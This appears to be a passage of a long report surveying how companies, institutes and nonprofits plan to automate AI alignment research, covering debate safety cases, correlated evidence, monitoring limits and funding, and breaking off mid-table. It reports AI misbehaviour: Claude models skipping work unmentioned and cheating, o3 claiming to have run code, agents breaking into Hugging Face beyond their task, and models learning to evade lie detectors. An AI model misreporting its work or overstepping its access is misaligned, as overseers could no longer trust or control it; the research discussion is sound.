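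Zvi Mowshowitz calls Musk's ideas about alignment "confused at best" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The Institute stopped collecting evidence about four weeks before xAI's new framework took effect, but the framework doesn't mention such a team either. The framework describes exact loss-of-control scenarios as speculative and hard to specify.

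xAI's risk framework has become less specific in some respects. The *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set out to give quantitative thresholds for misuse and loss of control. The 2026 version mentions risk tiers and safety margins without giving numbers. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI also planned under the earlier framework to publish information about its internal use of AI, which could have shown how much of its research Grok does. The new framework drops that plan.

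### Shanghai AI Laboratory

China's most detailed public framework, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They published the first version in July 2025 and have since released version 2.0.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adapt version 2.0 for models that anyone can download. They say the original framework has "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings, and that both cover loss of control. If a model crosses a yellow line, the developer can check who its users are, restrict its inputs and outputs, and control where people deploy it. Like the second line of defence in Google DeepMind's plan, these measures contain a risky model rather than align it.

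The laboratory makes more active use of AI in its own tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the laboratory's red-blue method for finding software vulnerabilities and patching them automatically. In security work, a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it. The laboratory has also added 17 difficult scenarios to its tests of autonomous cyberattacks.

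Like debate, this uses an opponent to expose weaknesses that the defender would miss. It also avoids debate's hardest problem, because developers can test whether a patch stops the attack and nobody has to be persuaded. That makes it a good task for AI, but success at it is little evidence that AI can determine whether a model has the right goals.

Researchers at the laboratory have also worked on weak-to-strong methods. In *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024), Zhanhui Zhou and colleagues steered a large model without retraining it. They took a small model before and after alignment training, measured how the training had changed its preferences, and used the difference to choose among the large model's possible continuations. Evaluating the continuations with small models takes little compute. The method could pass on preferences that a small model can learn, but it gives no reason to expect good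 guidance on questions the small model doesn't understand.

### Open weights and oversight

Chinese developers release many of their best models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. This rules out much of the AI assistance with safety that other companies plan to use. Google DeepMind and OpenAI want AI to monitor models while they run, but a developer can ensure this only on servers it controls. It can't monitor or recall a model that people have downloaded.

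Alignment training is easier to undo as well. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples reversed a model's safety training. An attacker doesn't have to write the examples, because the aligned model can produce them. Users can also weaken the training by accident when they adapt a model for a harmless purpose. Changing the largest models takes a lot of compute and expertise, but a capable group can do it once and share the result with everyone else.

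So even if a developer used excellent AI judges to align an open-weight model, other people could remove much of the benefit. Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material out of the training data more durable, because a user can't reactivate an ability the model never learned. The model could still use such material if someone supplied it later. Sorting the data is a natural task for AI, although researchers don't yet know how to reliably identify what to remove at scale. Filtering also mainly prevents misuse and doesn't give the model better goals.

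The open-weight framework leaves loss of control off its list of risks because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They describe the evidence fairly, but I find the omission hard to reconcile with their point that developers of open-weight models can't monitor them or make anyone install a fix. Both limitations would matter a great deal if a model turned out to have dangerous goals. They plan to add loss of control if better evidence appears.

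Open weights also help alignment research by letting outside researchers study a model's internal activity, which they usually can't do through a company's online service. Researchers can also run a strong model on their own machines as a critic, judge or research agent. Chinese developers may therefore be supplying a good deal of the AI that other people use for alignment, even when they have no plan of their own.

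Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) developed the open-weight framework with Concordia AI. It released GLM-5.3 in stages as a compromise. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai opened access to more people through its own service. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This approach gives a developer some time to use AI monitors and auditors, though it can no longer use the monitors once the weights are public.

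### What Chinese companies have published

The Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai when it collected its evidence in the first half of 2026. Z.ai's joint framework came out later that year. All three had signed Chinese industry commitments, updated in July 2025, on matters such as transparency and incident response. The institute also found no public strategy for existential risk from DeepSeek or Alibaba, so it had no AI-assisted alignment plan to assess for either company. It didn't rate Moonshot or Tencent.

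Z.ai told the institute that it has an internal strategy for such risks but hasn't published one. It endorsed the principles that models should reason in a way people can understand and that developers should be careful with training that could teach a model to disguise its reasoning. Both principles would help AI monitors as much as human ones. However, Z.ai described a safety team of more than ten technical staff that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. Alibaba divides its safety work between the team behind its Qwen models and the company's security team.

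Technical papers, unlike the policies, show that several of these companies already use AI to judge AI. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3 (2024) describes using the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions whose answers no program can check. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes a model that compares its own answers using written criteria and learns from the results.

Both methods use AI as a judge instead of a person. They save a lot of human labour and may well improve the answers, but they don't help an overseer understand something difficult. If the model has a blind spot, it can miss the same mistake both when writing an answer and when grading it. Moonshot reduces this risk by also training the judge on tasks with checkable results, but this helps only as far as the judge's skill carries over to tasks without checkable results.

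Tencent's AI Lab has studied debate. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), Tian Liang and colleagues had AI models argue before an AI judge to improve translations and answers to tricky arithmetic questions. They found that the judge might not be fair when the debaters were different models, a useful warning for anyone who wants to use debate for oversight. The study aimed to get better answers, not to help a person catch a dishonest AI.

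Such papers describe what researchers did with particular models, but they don't commit a company to using AI to align its next model or to checking whether the AI judges are right.

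## Government institutes and research that is hard to check

Every plan to hand alignment research to AI depends on people noticing when the research is wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests companies' models and does its own research, has written more than any other public institution about what happens if they don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues, all at the institute when they wrote their paper, argue that AIs doing alignment research could convince everyone that a dangerous model is safe, even without a hidden agenda.

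The problem is fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise. A task is fuzzy if nobody can write down exact criteria for it. Recognizing a bus in a photo is fuzzy, but people get it right. On a hard-to-supervise task, people's judgement is wrong in systematic ways, so a second opinion may well repeat the first mistake.

### The argument in five premises

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AI agents doing the research aren't scheming, meaning that they don't covertly pursue a hidden goal. The argument then runs as follows:

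1. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model isn't scheming. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Nobody can measure this directly, because a developer can't give a very capable model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. The developer has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge how much each one reveals and how to combine them. Both judgements are hard to supervise.
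3. Flawed human judgement lets some mistakes through, and agents that learn from that judgement will keep making them.
4. Reviewers will find AI's mistakes harder to spot than those of human researchers.
5. Other sciences can correct their mistakes later, but in alignment the correction could come too late.

The fourth premise matters because human research is full of errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Agents also produce more work than reviewers have time to read, and some of it may rest on arguments that no person can follow.

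This premise is mostly a forecast. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's AI errors are fairly easy to catch, and they don't measure how error rates compare between reviewed AI research and reviewed human research. They suggest an experiment that would help, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance.

On the fifth premise, they point to the aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. They could be wrong for decades without serious harm, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a model is safe may release it.

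That is true of the worst failures but less true of milder ones. OpenAI began withdrawing an overly flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it, so the company learned from a mistake its tests had missed. Current models provide plenty of feedback like this. But someone still has to decide what it implies about a model that can hide its intentions, and that judgment is also hard to supervise.

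### With a benchmark and without one

Anthropic cites this argument to explain why letting its agents work on ten known alignment failures was comparatively safe. Benchmark scores showed whether a method for reducing deception worked, so it did not matter if a reviewer liked a bad idea.

Suppose the agent has to say whether the same method will keep the company's next flagship model honest. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements persist after extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they describe their benchmarks as only proxies for misbehaviour in real use. The agent could write a persuasive report for or against the method, and the people grading the report wouldn't know the answer either. A benchmark makes the search for methods easy to check, but it doesn't make it easier to decide how far to trust the winning method.

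*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of UK AISI's alignment team, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but could kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but might be misleading. A developer can test an AI meant to make money on a virtual trading account and then on a real one, which gives fairly direct feedback at a tolerable risk. Even a vague idea for capabilities research eventually affects benchmark scores. The direct way to test whether a superintelligence is aligned would be to build it, which would be dangerous if it were not.

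If this is right, it undermines Google DeepMind's expectation that AI will speed up safety and capability research at similar rates. One reader of the note replied that AI has improved quickly but continuously, with small gaps between models. If the gaps stay small, each model is similar enough to the next that developers can learn a lot from testing it. The note lists this among the disagreements that determine how serious the problem is.

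### Ten papers that share a mistake

Even if each piece of research is sound, people can make mistakes when they combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If all ten depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave, a flaw in that theory could make them all wrong.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. Each paper reports a different test, and a model that isn't scheming always passes. All the tests depend on the assumption that the model can't tell a test from real use. If that assumption is true, a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case a scheming model recognizes and passes every test.

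Each paper can be completely honest about this. It would report that a scheming model passes its test 55% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1). A developer who treats the papers as independent will multiply the 55% by itself once for every paper. The correct chance that a scheming model passes n tests is

0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1,

which never falls below 10%, however many tests there are. The table shows the chance that the model is scheming after it passes every test.

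| Tests passed | Treating the papers as independent | Allowing for the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 2.4% |

After ten papers, the developer thinks the risk is about 1 in 1,600, but it is about 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The next ten papers hardly reduce the actual risk. One test that didn't depend on the assumption, and that a scheming model would pass half the time, would reduce it from 2.5% to 1.2%.

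In this example the developer could find the shared assumption by reading the papers. Bowkis and colleagues expect some connections to be much harder to see. Agents built from the same model share their training data and its blind spots, and a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two seem related. A correlation can also appear suddenly, for example when a new model gains an ability that every earlier paper had ruled out.

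Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the paper, argues that science is trustworthy mainly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize each other. A field that relies on copies of one model loses much of this protection. He adds that reviewers can't solve this by checking only the important judgements, because an agent makes dozens of small ones whenever it writes code or decides which results to plot.

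Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers would simplify the calculations, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents periodically write a small set of new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and its success would show how much of the original findings the new studies had preserved. People would have much less to read, but a faithful summary would repeat any mistake the original papers shared.

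They see two ways to train agents to do hard-to-supervise work well. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can mark, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing new ones. But this is difficult to confirm if people cannot mark the new tests. The other is scalable oversight, including debate, which breaks a hard question into easier ones. Some of the easier questions will still be matters of judgement, and current debate methods have no good way to combine answers that are uncertain and correlated.

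### A safety case built on debate

The institute had already tried to work out what debate could prove. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for an AI trained through debate. Many of the details are hypothetical and depend on research that nobody has done yet.

The sketch concerns a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company. One copy gives advice and can't run code. Another spends a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in an offline data centre working on a task that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the AI sabotages research, for example by faking results.

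The argument for the second copy has four linked claims:

1. Debate training has worked, in the sense that neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because the company keeps training the AI through debates about its answers and actions.
4. The AI can't do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

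Each claim depends on the ones before it. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, so a typical run contains one bad action. If sabotaging a paper unnoticed takes ten bad actions, and they occur independently, the chance of sabotage in any run is less than one in a million. If 1% of actions were bad, a typical run would contain ten, and about half of all runs would have enough for sabotage.

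These invented figures are reassuring only if the errors are spread out. Over 1,000 runs, an error rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 bad actions, enough to sabotage 100 papers if the AI saves them for that purpose. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop one run from building on another. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating, because they think alike. Such coordination would again produce correlated errors, but the AI would be causing them deliberately.

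They are frank about what is missing:

- **Exploration.** A model could avoid trying strategies that it doesn't want training to reinforce, such as a strong counterargument it would rather people didn't learn about. Training would then seem to have finished when it hadn't. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap and don't know how to rule it out.
- **Human judges.** Buhl and colleagues expect that getting reliable judgements from people will be one of the hardest parts. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the sketch, points out that Anthropic's research agenda also treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate.
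- **The debate rules.** The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which works only for stable arguments. It also lacks cross-examination, so a debater could get away with using a word in two senses.
- **Unarguable knowledge.** A good researcher's sense of which project is promising may be impossible to defend step by step, so debate might not be able to assess it.
- **Higher stakes.** If a single action could cause a disaster, a low error rate isn't enough, and correcting the AI afterwards doesn't help.

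Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They hope a developer could strengthen it by combining debate with independent evidence, such as tests of the model's behaviour, so that a flaw in one argument wouldn't ruin the whole case. The 2026 paper, which three of the four wrote with Bowkis, explains why such independence is hard to establish. Strengthening the case this way therefore looks harder than they had hoped, but still possible, because a proof about debate and a measurement of a model's internal activity probably share fewer assumptions than ten behavioural tests do.

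*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the whole approach from the perspective of safety engineering, arguing that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers use a safety case to think about hazards throughout a system's life, while AI researchers tend to write one to justify a system they have already developed. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most, because it specifies how to train the AI and how to keep training it during use. But it covers in detail only one way of sabotaging research, and malicious code and escape from the data centre would still need similar arguments.

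### The Alignment Project

According to the research agenda of UK AISI's alignment team, the institute breaks alignment proposals into safety case sketches and then looks for other researchers to work on the missing parts. It pays them mainly through the Alignment Project, an international fund that started in July 2025 with £15 million.

By February 2026 the fund's total had reached £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other backers include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Amazon and Anthropic would also supply computing power. So some of the companies that want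 to automate alignment are helping to pay for research into whether anyone could trust the results.

Demand far exceeded the money available. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which 101 reached the final stage and 60 won grants of £50,000 to £1 million. In February the institute planned to open a second round that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, but that other academic grants should follow.

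The fund covers much more than AI-assisted research, including economics, cognitive science and the mathematics of learning. The institute described three grants in February. One went to economists who study rules and incentives for AI systems, and another to physicists who want to make training more predictable. The third, which is closer to AI-assisted alignment, supports Scientist AI, a system from the nonprofit LawZero in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

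The list of questions that the institute wanted applicants to work on leans more towards AI oversight. UK AISI explained that many of them concern scalable oversight and debate because its own team had worked on those areas, not because it considers them more important. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* includes several that bear directly on whether people can trust an AI's research:

- How can people tell whether several pieces of evidence from an AI are really independent?
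- Can better debate rules stop debaters from exploiting judges' biases?
- Can a weak but trusted system learn to solve problems by questioning a stronger one that it doesn't trust?
- How can people safely take an AI's advice when many different answers would be equally good?

The last question concerns another way bad research could pass review. Suppose a developer asks an AI to design an experiment, and ten designs would work equally well. A misaligned AI could always choose the one that leaves a security hole it can use later. Reviewers would rightly approve the design each time, because it would answer the research question.

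One remedy would be to make the AI choose at random among the good answers. The institute discusses a crude version, which accepts an answer only if its hash, a short code computed from the text, has a particular value. An AI could get around this by rewording its preferred answer until the hash had that value. Researchers would need to restrict the choices that matter, such as the design of the experiment, and not just the wording.

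UK AISI also assesses companies' models, and in April 2026 it published an update on how it tests whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research. The institute thus treats automated alignment research as something to test and make trustworthy. Buhl and colleagues think early, carefully contained systems might do essential alignment work. They planned to develop a safety case for this, but their sketch gives no date for relying on one.

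### Other public bodies

Few other public bodies have addressed how AI should do safety research. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tests models for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks, and works with companies on voluntary standards. Its role is to assess AI developers rather than to use AI for alignment research. The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and the code requires them to assess the risk of losing control of a model but largely lets them decide how to align it.

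The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence for governments. Its second edition came out in February 2026. It doesn't fund research or recommend particular policies, so it has no programme of its own for AI to carry out. The Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes support automated oversight indirectly, through the Alignment Project.

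Besides supporting the Alignment Project, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024. The original plan was for AI to help write a mathematical description of a real system, such as an electricity grid, along with a proof that another AI could run the grid within safe limits. The AI research assistant's work would be unusually easy to check, since a computer can verify the proof. People would still have to judge whether the description matches the real grid, because a valid proof based on a wrong description might not prevent a blackout.

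## Nonprofit organizations for and against automated safety research

Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau worked with Bowkis and colleagues on the UK institute's argument that automated alignment research could mislead everyone. They have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to use AI to speed up alignment research. Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nobody has a strong argument that the AI companies' plans will work (Reed, 2026).

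These positions are compatible because a plan can be alarming and still better than the alternatives. Nonprofits disagree mainly about whether automating safety research is better than the alternatives.

### The case for planning around AI labour

Joe Carlsmith makes a detailed case for the plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Carlsmith used to advise the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and later moved to Anthropic. Like Google DeepMind, Carlsmith worries that people won't have time to do all the safety work themselves once AI automates capability research.

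Carlsmith therefore wants developers to aim for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term adapted from Leike. This is AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building it can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence directly, and Carlsmith thinks it is probably much easier.

How far people can trust such an AI depends on how they judge its work. In some research, people can measure progress with a single number. Other research resembles ordinary science, where experiments and predictions help people agree without one. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith includes threat models, safety cases and Google DeepMind's 2025 plan in this category. Einstein's theory of relativity isn't conceptual research in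 this sense, because physicists could test it.

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first, then using that automated work to learn how far to trust AI on conceptual questions. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also run a simulated civilization and check an AI's forecasts about it. Carlsmith accepts that such tests are harder to run on the subjects most like conceptual alignment research, where people often don't know the right answer.

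A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* doubts that effort can close this gap, arguing that only capability research can ultimately rely on objective measures such as revenue or chip production.

### A century of research or six years

Marius Hobbhahn (2025) gives a timeline for the plan in *What's the short timeline plan?* Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, but wrote in a personal capacity. In this timeline, AI reliably does eight-hour machine-learning engineering tasks in 2026, can replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, and gives companies between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028. The 2026 date looks a little early, since OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October 2026.

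Hobbhahn argues that a company that won't accept a delay of more than three months must at least keep its model from being stolen and ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research isn't scheming successfully. The company would then use this AI largely for safety research, and might do a century of human work in less than a year. One commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?* objected that a plan built around government action would look very different. Another thought that monitoring an AI's readable reasoning would very likely be enough to meet the scheming condition, without the rest of Hobbhahn's list.

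Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, has given a much lower figure. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes a scenario that Greenblatt considers quite optimistic. It has one year of AI that speeds up work threefold and one year of AI that speeds it up tenfold, but delays and other costs take away half the benefit. The extra work comes to

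((3 − 1) + (10 − 1)) / 2 = 5.5 years,

close to Greenblatt's figure of six. Part of the difference is probably that Hobbhahn has in mind many copies of an AI as good as a top researcher, while Greenblatt's estimate covers more modest help. But a safety team that expects a century of extra work will make very different plans from one that expects six years.

### Handing over the work

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) considers what happens when people hand over to AI virtually all the work of building and aligning its successors, as well as the strategic decisions.

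The first AI that developers hand over to could have faults, as long as it were aligned, wise and competent enough to make the next generation more so. Later generations could then correct those faults. Redwood calls this the "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like this exists, but not that developers can easily reach it. It tentatively estimates that AIs with a good start and perhaps a month's lead over other dangers would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. However, the good start is the hard part, and Redwood thinks a rushed handover would bring "huge risks".

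In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long tasks that are hard to check. On a small project that involved reproducing a published paper, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. When asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted that it hadn't. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. When other copies of the model were asked to review the work, they sometimes accepted a misleading write-up, even when Greenblatt had told them what kind of cheating to look for.

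This evidence is mostly one researcher's experience with tasks that tend to bring out the problem, and newer Claude models have since been released. In April 2026 Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would become much less of a problem within a year on comparably difficult tasks, but thought it very likely to persist on questions where even experts disagree. Greenblatt uses "Slopolis" to describe the resulting danger that highly capable AI produces poor research that looks good.

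### Money for people and agents

Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Redwood is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Resolution, which began in June, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), received $160 million, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far.

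These are not budgets for automated research. Resolution also employs theorists, and *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* rules out large training runs. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, one researcher says they joined partly to try using AI in their work, but worried that automating alignment research might also improve AI's general capabilities. The researcher guessed that Resolution would avoid this by making good use of existing models.

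The Foresight Institute funds automation more directly, though on a much smaller scale. It grants about $5 million a year across four areas, including automated research and forecasting. It wants to support open-source agents that can read papers, propose hypotheses and run experiments.

### Building the checking tools now

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn argues that developers can automate some safety work before AI can act as a researcher, because current models can already carry out procedures that people have designed. Hobbhahn calls this pipeline automation and is much more sceptical that current models can do research automation, where AI also comes up with the ideas.

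Hobbhahn thinks four kinds of work seem promising: building evaluations, attacking models to find their weaknesses, training monitors, and labelling the features that researchers find inside a model. For evaluations, AI would first write complex test scenarios to a human specification, and later it would also decide which dangers to test for. With the tools already in place, a safety team could connect each new model and benefit from it as soon as it arrived.

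Hobbhahn expects more capable AI to make nearly all of this preparation obsolete, so it may be better to wait on some projects. If a project would take people a year, but agents available in six months could finish it in one month, waiting would deliver the result five months sooner. This doesn't work for the tools used to check those agents, because people need the tools before they can trust the agents' work.

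Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds AI systems that investigate other AI systems. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), its researchers used one model to hold conversations with OpenAI's o3 and look for false claims. They found that o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. It also claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. An automated researcher that behaved this way would report experiments it had not run.

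FAR.AI, another nonprofit, has tested whether a lie detector can help train an honest model. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave used a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Answers it flagged went to a more expensive rater who could recognize the lies. Cheaper raters judged the rest and tended to prefer the lies. The experiments used a dataset of 65,000 examples with truthful and deceptive answers.

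The results depended on the detector and the training method. In reinforcement learning, where the model tried out its own answers, it could learn to lie without setting off the detector, and some models ended up deceptive more than 85% of the time. A detector that caught enough lies prevented this, as did a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model. When the model learned from fixed pairs of answers, deception stayed below 25% with realistic detectors. So training against a lie detector can work, but a developer who uses a weak one could get a dishonest model that the detector misses.

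### The case that the helper is already dangerous

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for more than two decades, rejects the plan. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training produces AI with motives that nobody chose or understands. They say fairly weak AI might help people study what happens inside a model, but that understanding the problem would not by itself solve it.

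An AI able to solve alignment would need to be better than the best human researchers at understanding how minds work and go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think such an AI would already be too dangerous to trust. People couldn't reliably check its answer either, because they don't know how to recognize a correct solution. MIRI wants governments to agree internationally to stop the development of superintelligence.

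Carlsmith answers a similar claim, that any AI capable of serious science will scheme by default. Like Leike, Carlsmith thinks AI could do research in small tasks without having long-term goals. It may not need to know much about its own situation either. Researchers can also test the claim, because it implies that AI that doesn't scheme will be unable to do some kinds of science.

The evidence so far doesn't settle the argument. Anthropic's agents have invented training methods that outperformed human proposals, with no known sign of a long-term plan to gain power. However, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though they knew this was outside their task. MIRI can also reply that a solution to alignment isn't easy to check, unlike a benchmark score.

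In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith criticises another of the book's central arguments, that AI's strange motives would lead to disaster. He replies that disaster doesn't logically follow, because an AI could have very odd preferences and still not want to seize power.

### Relying on AI to explain AI

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) warned a US Senate subcommittee that people could lose track of what automated researchers are doing. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. People are now like managers with AI employees. If AI takes over the whole research process, they will be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, and will depend on AI-generated explanations to understand what is happening. Kokotajlo gives this about a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028.

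*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Simon Lermen, 2026) estimates how much of the output of AI research agents people could read. If 10,000 agents each write 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, they produce nearly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of the total. Even if the agents wrote a hundred times more slowly, the readers could cover only about 1%. They wouldn't need to read everything, but they would need to trust whatever chose and summarized the important parts.

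Kokotajlo also expects misbehaviour to become harder to notice. Models increasingly recognize tests, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and their hacking skills could help them hide evidence. A defender of the plan can reply that a company's board can hire auditors rather than rely on what managers say. People could likewise ask separately trained AI to check the explanations, or test the explanations on projects whose results they already know. Greenblatt's experience with gullible AI reviewers suggests such checks aren't reliable yet.

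Kokotajlo proposes slowing the automation of AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly spend about half their compute on AI research and development, and he suggests cutting this to, for example, 10%. That would free about 40% of each company's compute for other uses, including safety research. His testimony doesn't propose a minimum share for safety, so companies could use all of the freed compute to serve customers.

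### AI that answers questions but has no goals

LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 with about $30 million, wants AI to help with science without acting as an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues describe Scientist AI, which the Alignment Project also supports. The system uses competing theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true and is supposed to have no goals of its own.

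Safety researchers could use LawZero's non-agentic Scientist AI to compare hypotheses or choose an experiment. Developers could also use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. LawZero therefore objects to relying on agents, but not to using AI for safety research.

This approach may be slower, because someone else has to run the experiments. It could also be easy to undo, since a user could turn the system into part of an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. The system's builders would also have to show that training hadn't accidentally given it goals.

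### Timing, visibility and acceptable risk

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI becomes useful for alignment before it becomes dangerous. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do expert-level alignment research, so developers would probably have such help for at least a while before they lose control. MIRI doubts that the AI would be safe to use in that period. Lermen expects automation to speed up capability research more than alignment research, which could make the period very short.

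People also disagree about whether humans would notice bad research. Redwood expects sloppy work to be reasonably noticeable, but thinks AI companies are biased against noticing it and may struggle to fix it. Kokotajlo fears that people may not notice serious misalignment until it is too late. Experiments with planted errors could narrow this disagreement, but they would be less informative about errors that no person can recognize.

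Even people who agreed on the facts could choose differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-prepared attempt to automate alignment has a 20% chance of ending in disaster, and a successful international pause has a 5% chance. If campaigners pursue only a pause and fail, nobody is prepared and the chance of disaster is 50%. Pursuing only a pause is then safer only if the chance of achieving one is more than two in three. Carlsmith thinks it would be unwise to count on a long pause, and Hobbhahn deliberately plans for a world without one.

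An opponent of the plan could accept those numbers and still object that no company has the right to impose a 20% risk on everyone else. But preparing for automated alignment doesn't rule out slowing down. Redwood would strongly prefer more time before a handover, and Carlsmith thinks extra time would still be extremely valuable once AI can do expert-level alignment research.

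## Automated AI research as both a danger and a means of safety

The companies that hope AI will take over alignment research also treat skill at AI research as a danger, and sometimes a single test measures both the useful skill and the dangerous one. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra look for real bugs from the company's own research experiments. Experienced researchers had needed hours or days to fix these bugs. In six of the tasks, the model had to find misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without a hint about what to look for, an ability that would make an AI useful as an alignment researcher. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the test in its assessment of dangerous capabilities, where a high enough score indicates a need for stronger safeguards.

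Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Lermen, who reports the result, adds that the researchers disagreed about timing and that at least one expected AI to make non-trivial contributions within one to two years. The sample is too small to represent the whole field, but the concern clearly isn't limited to people who oppose AI companies.

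### What the thresholds require

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) each contain two capability thresholds for AI research.

| Threshold | What the AI can do | What the company must do |
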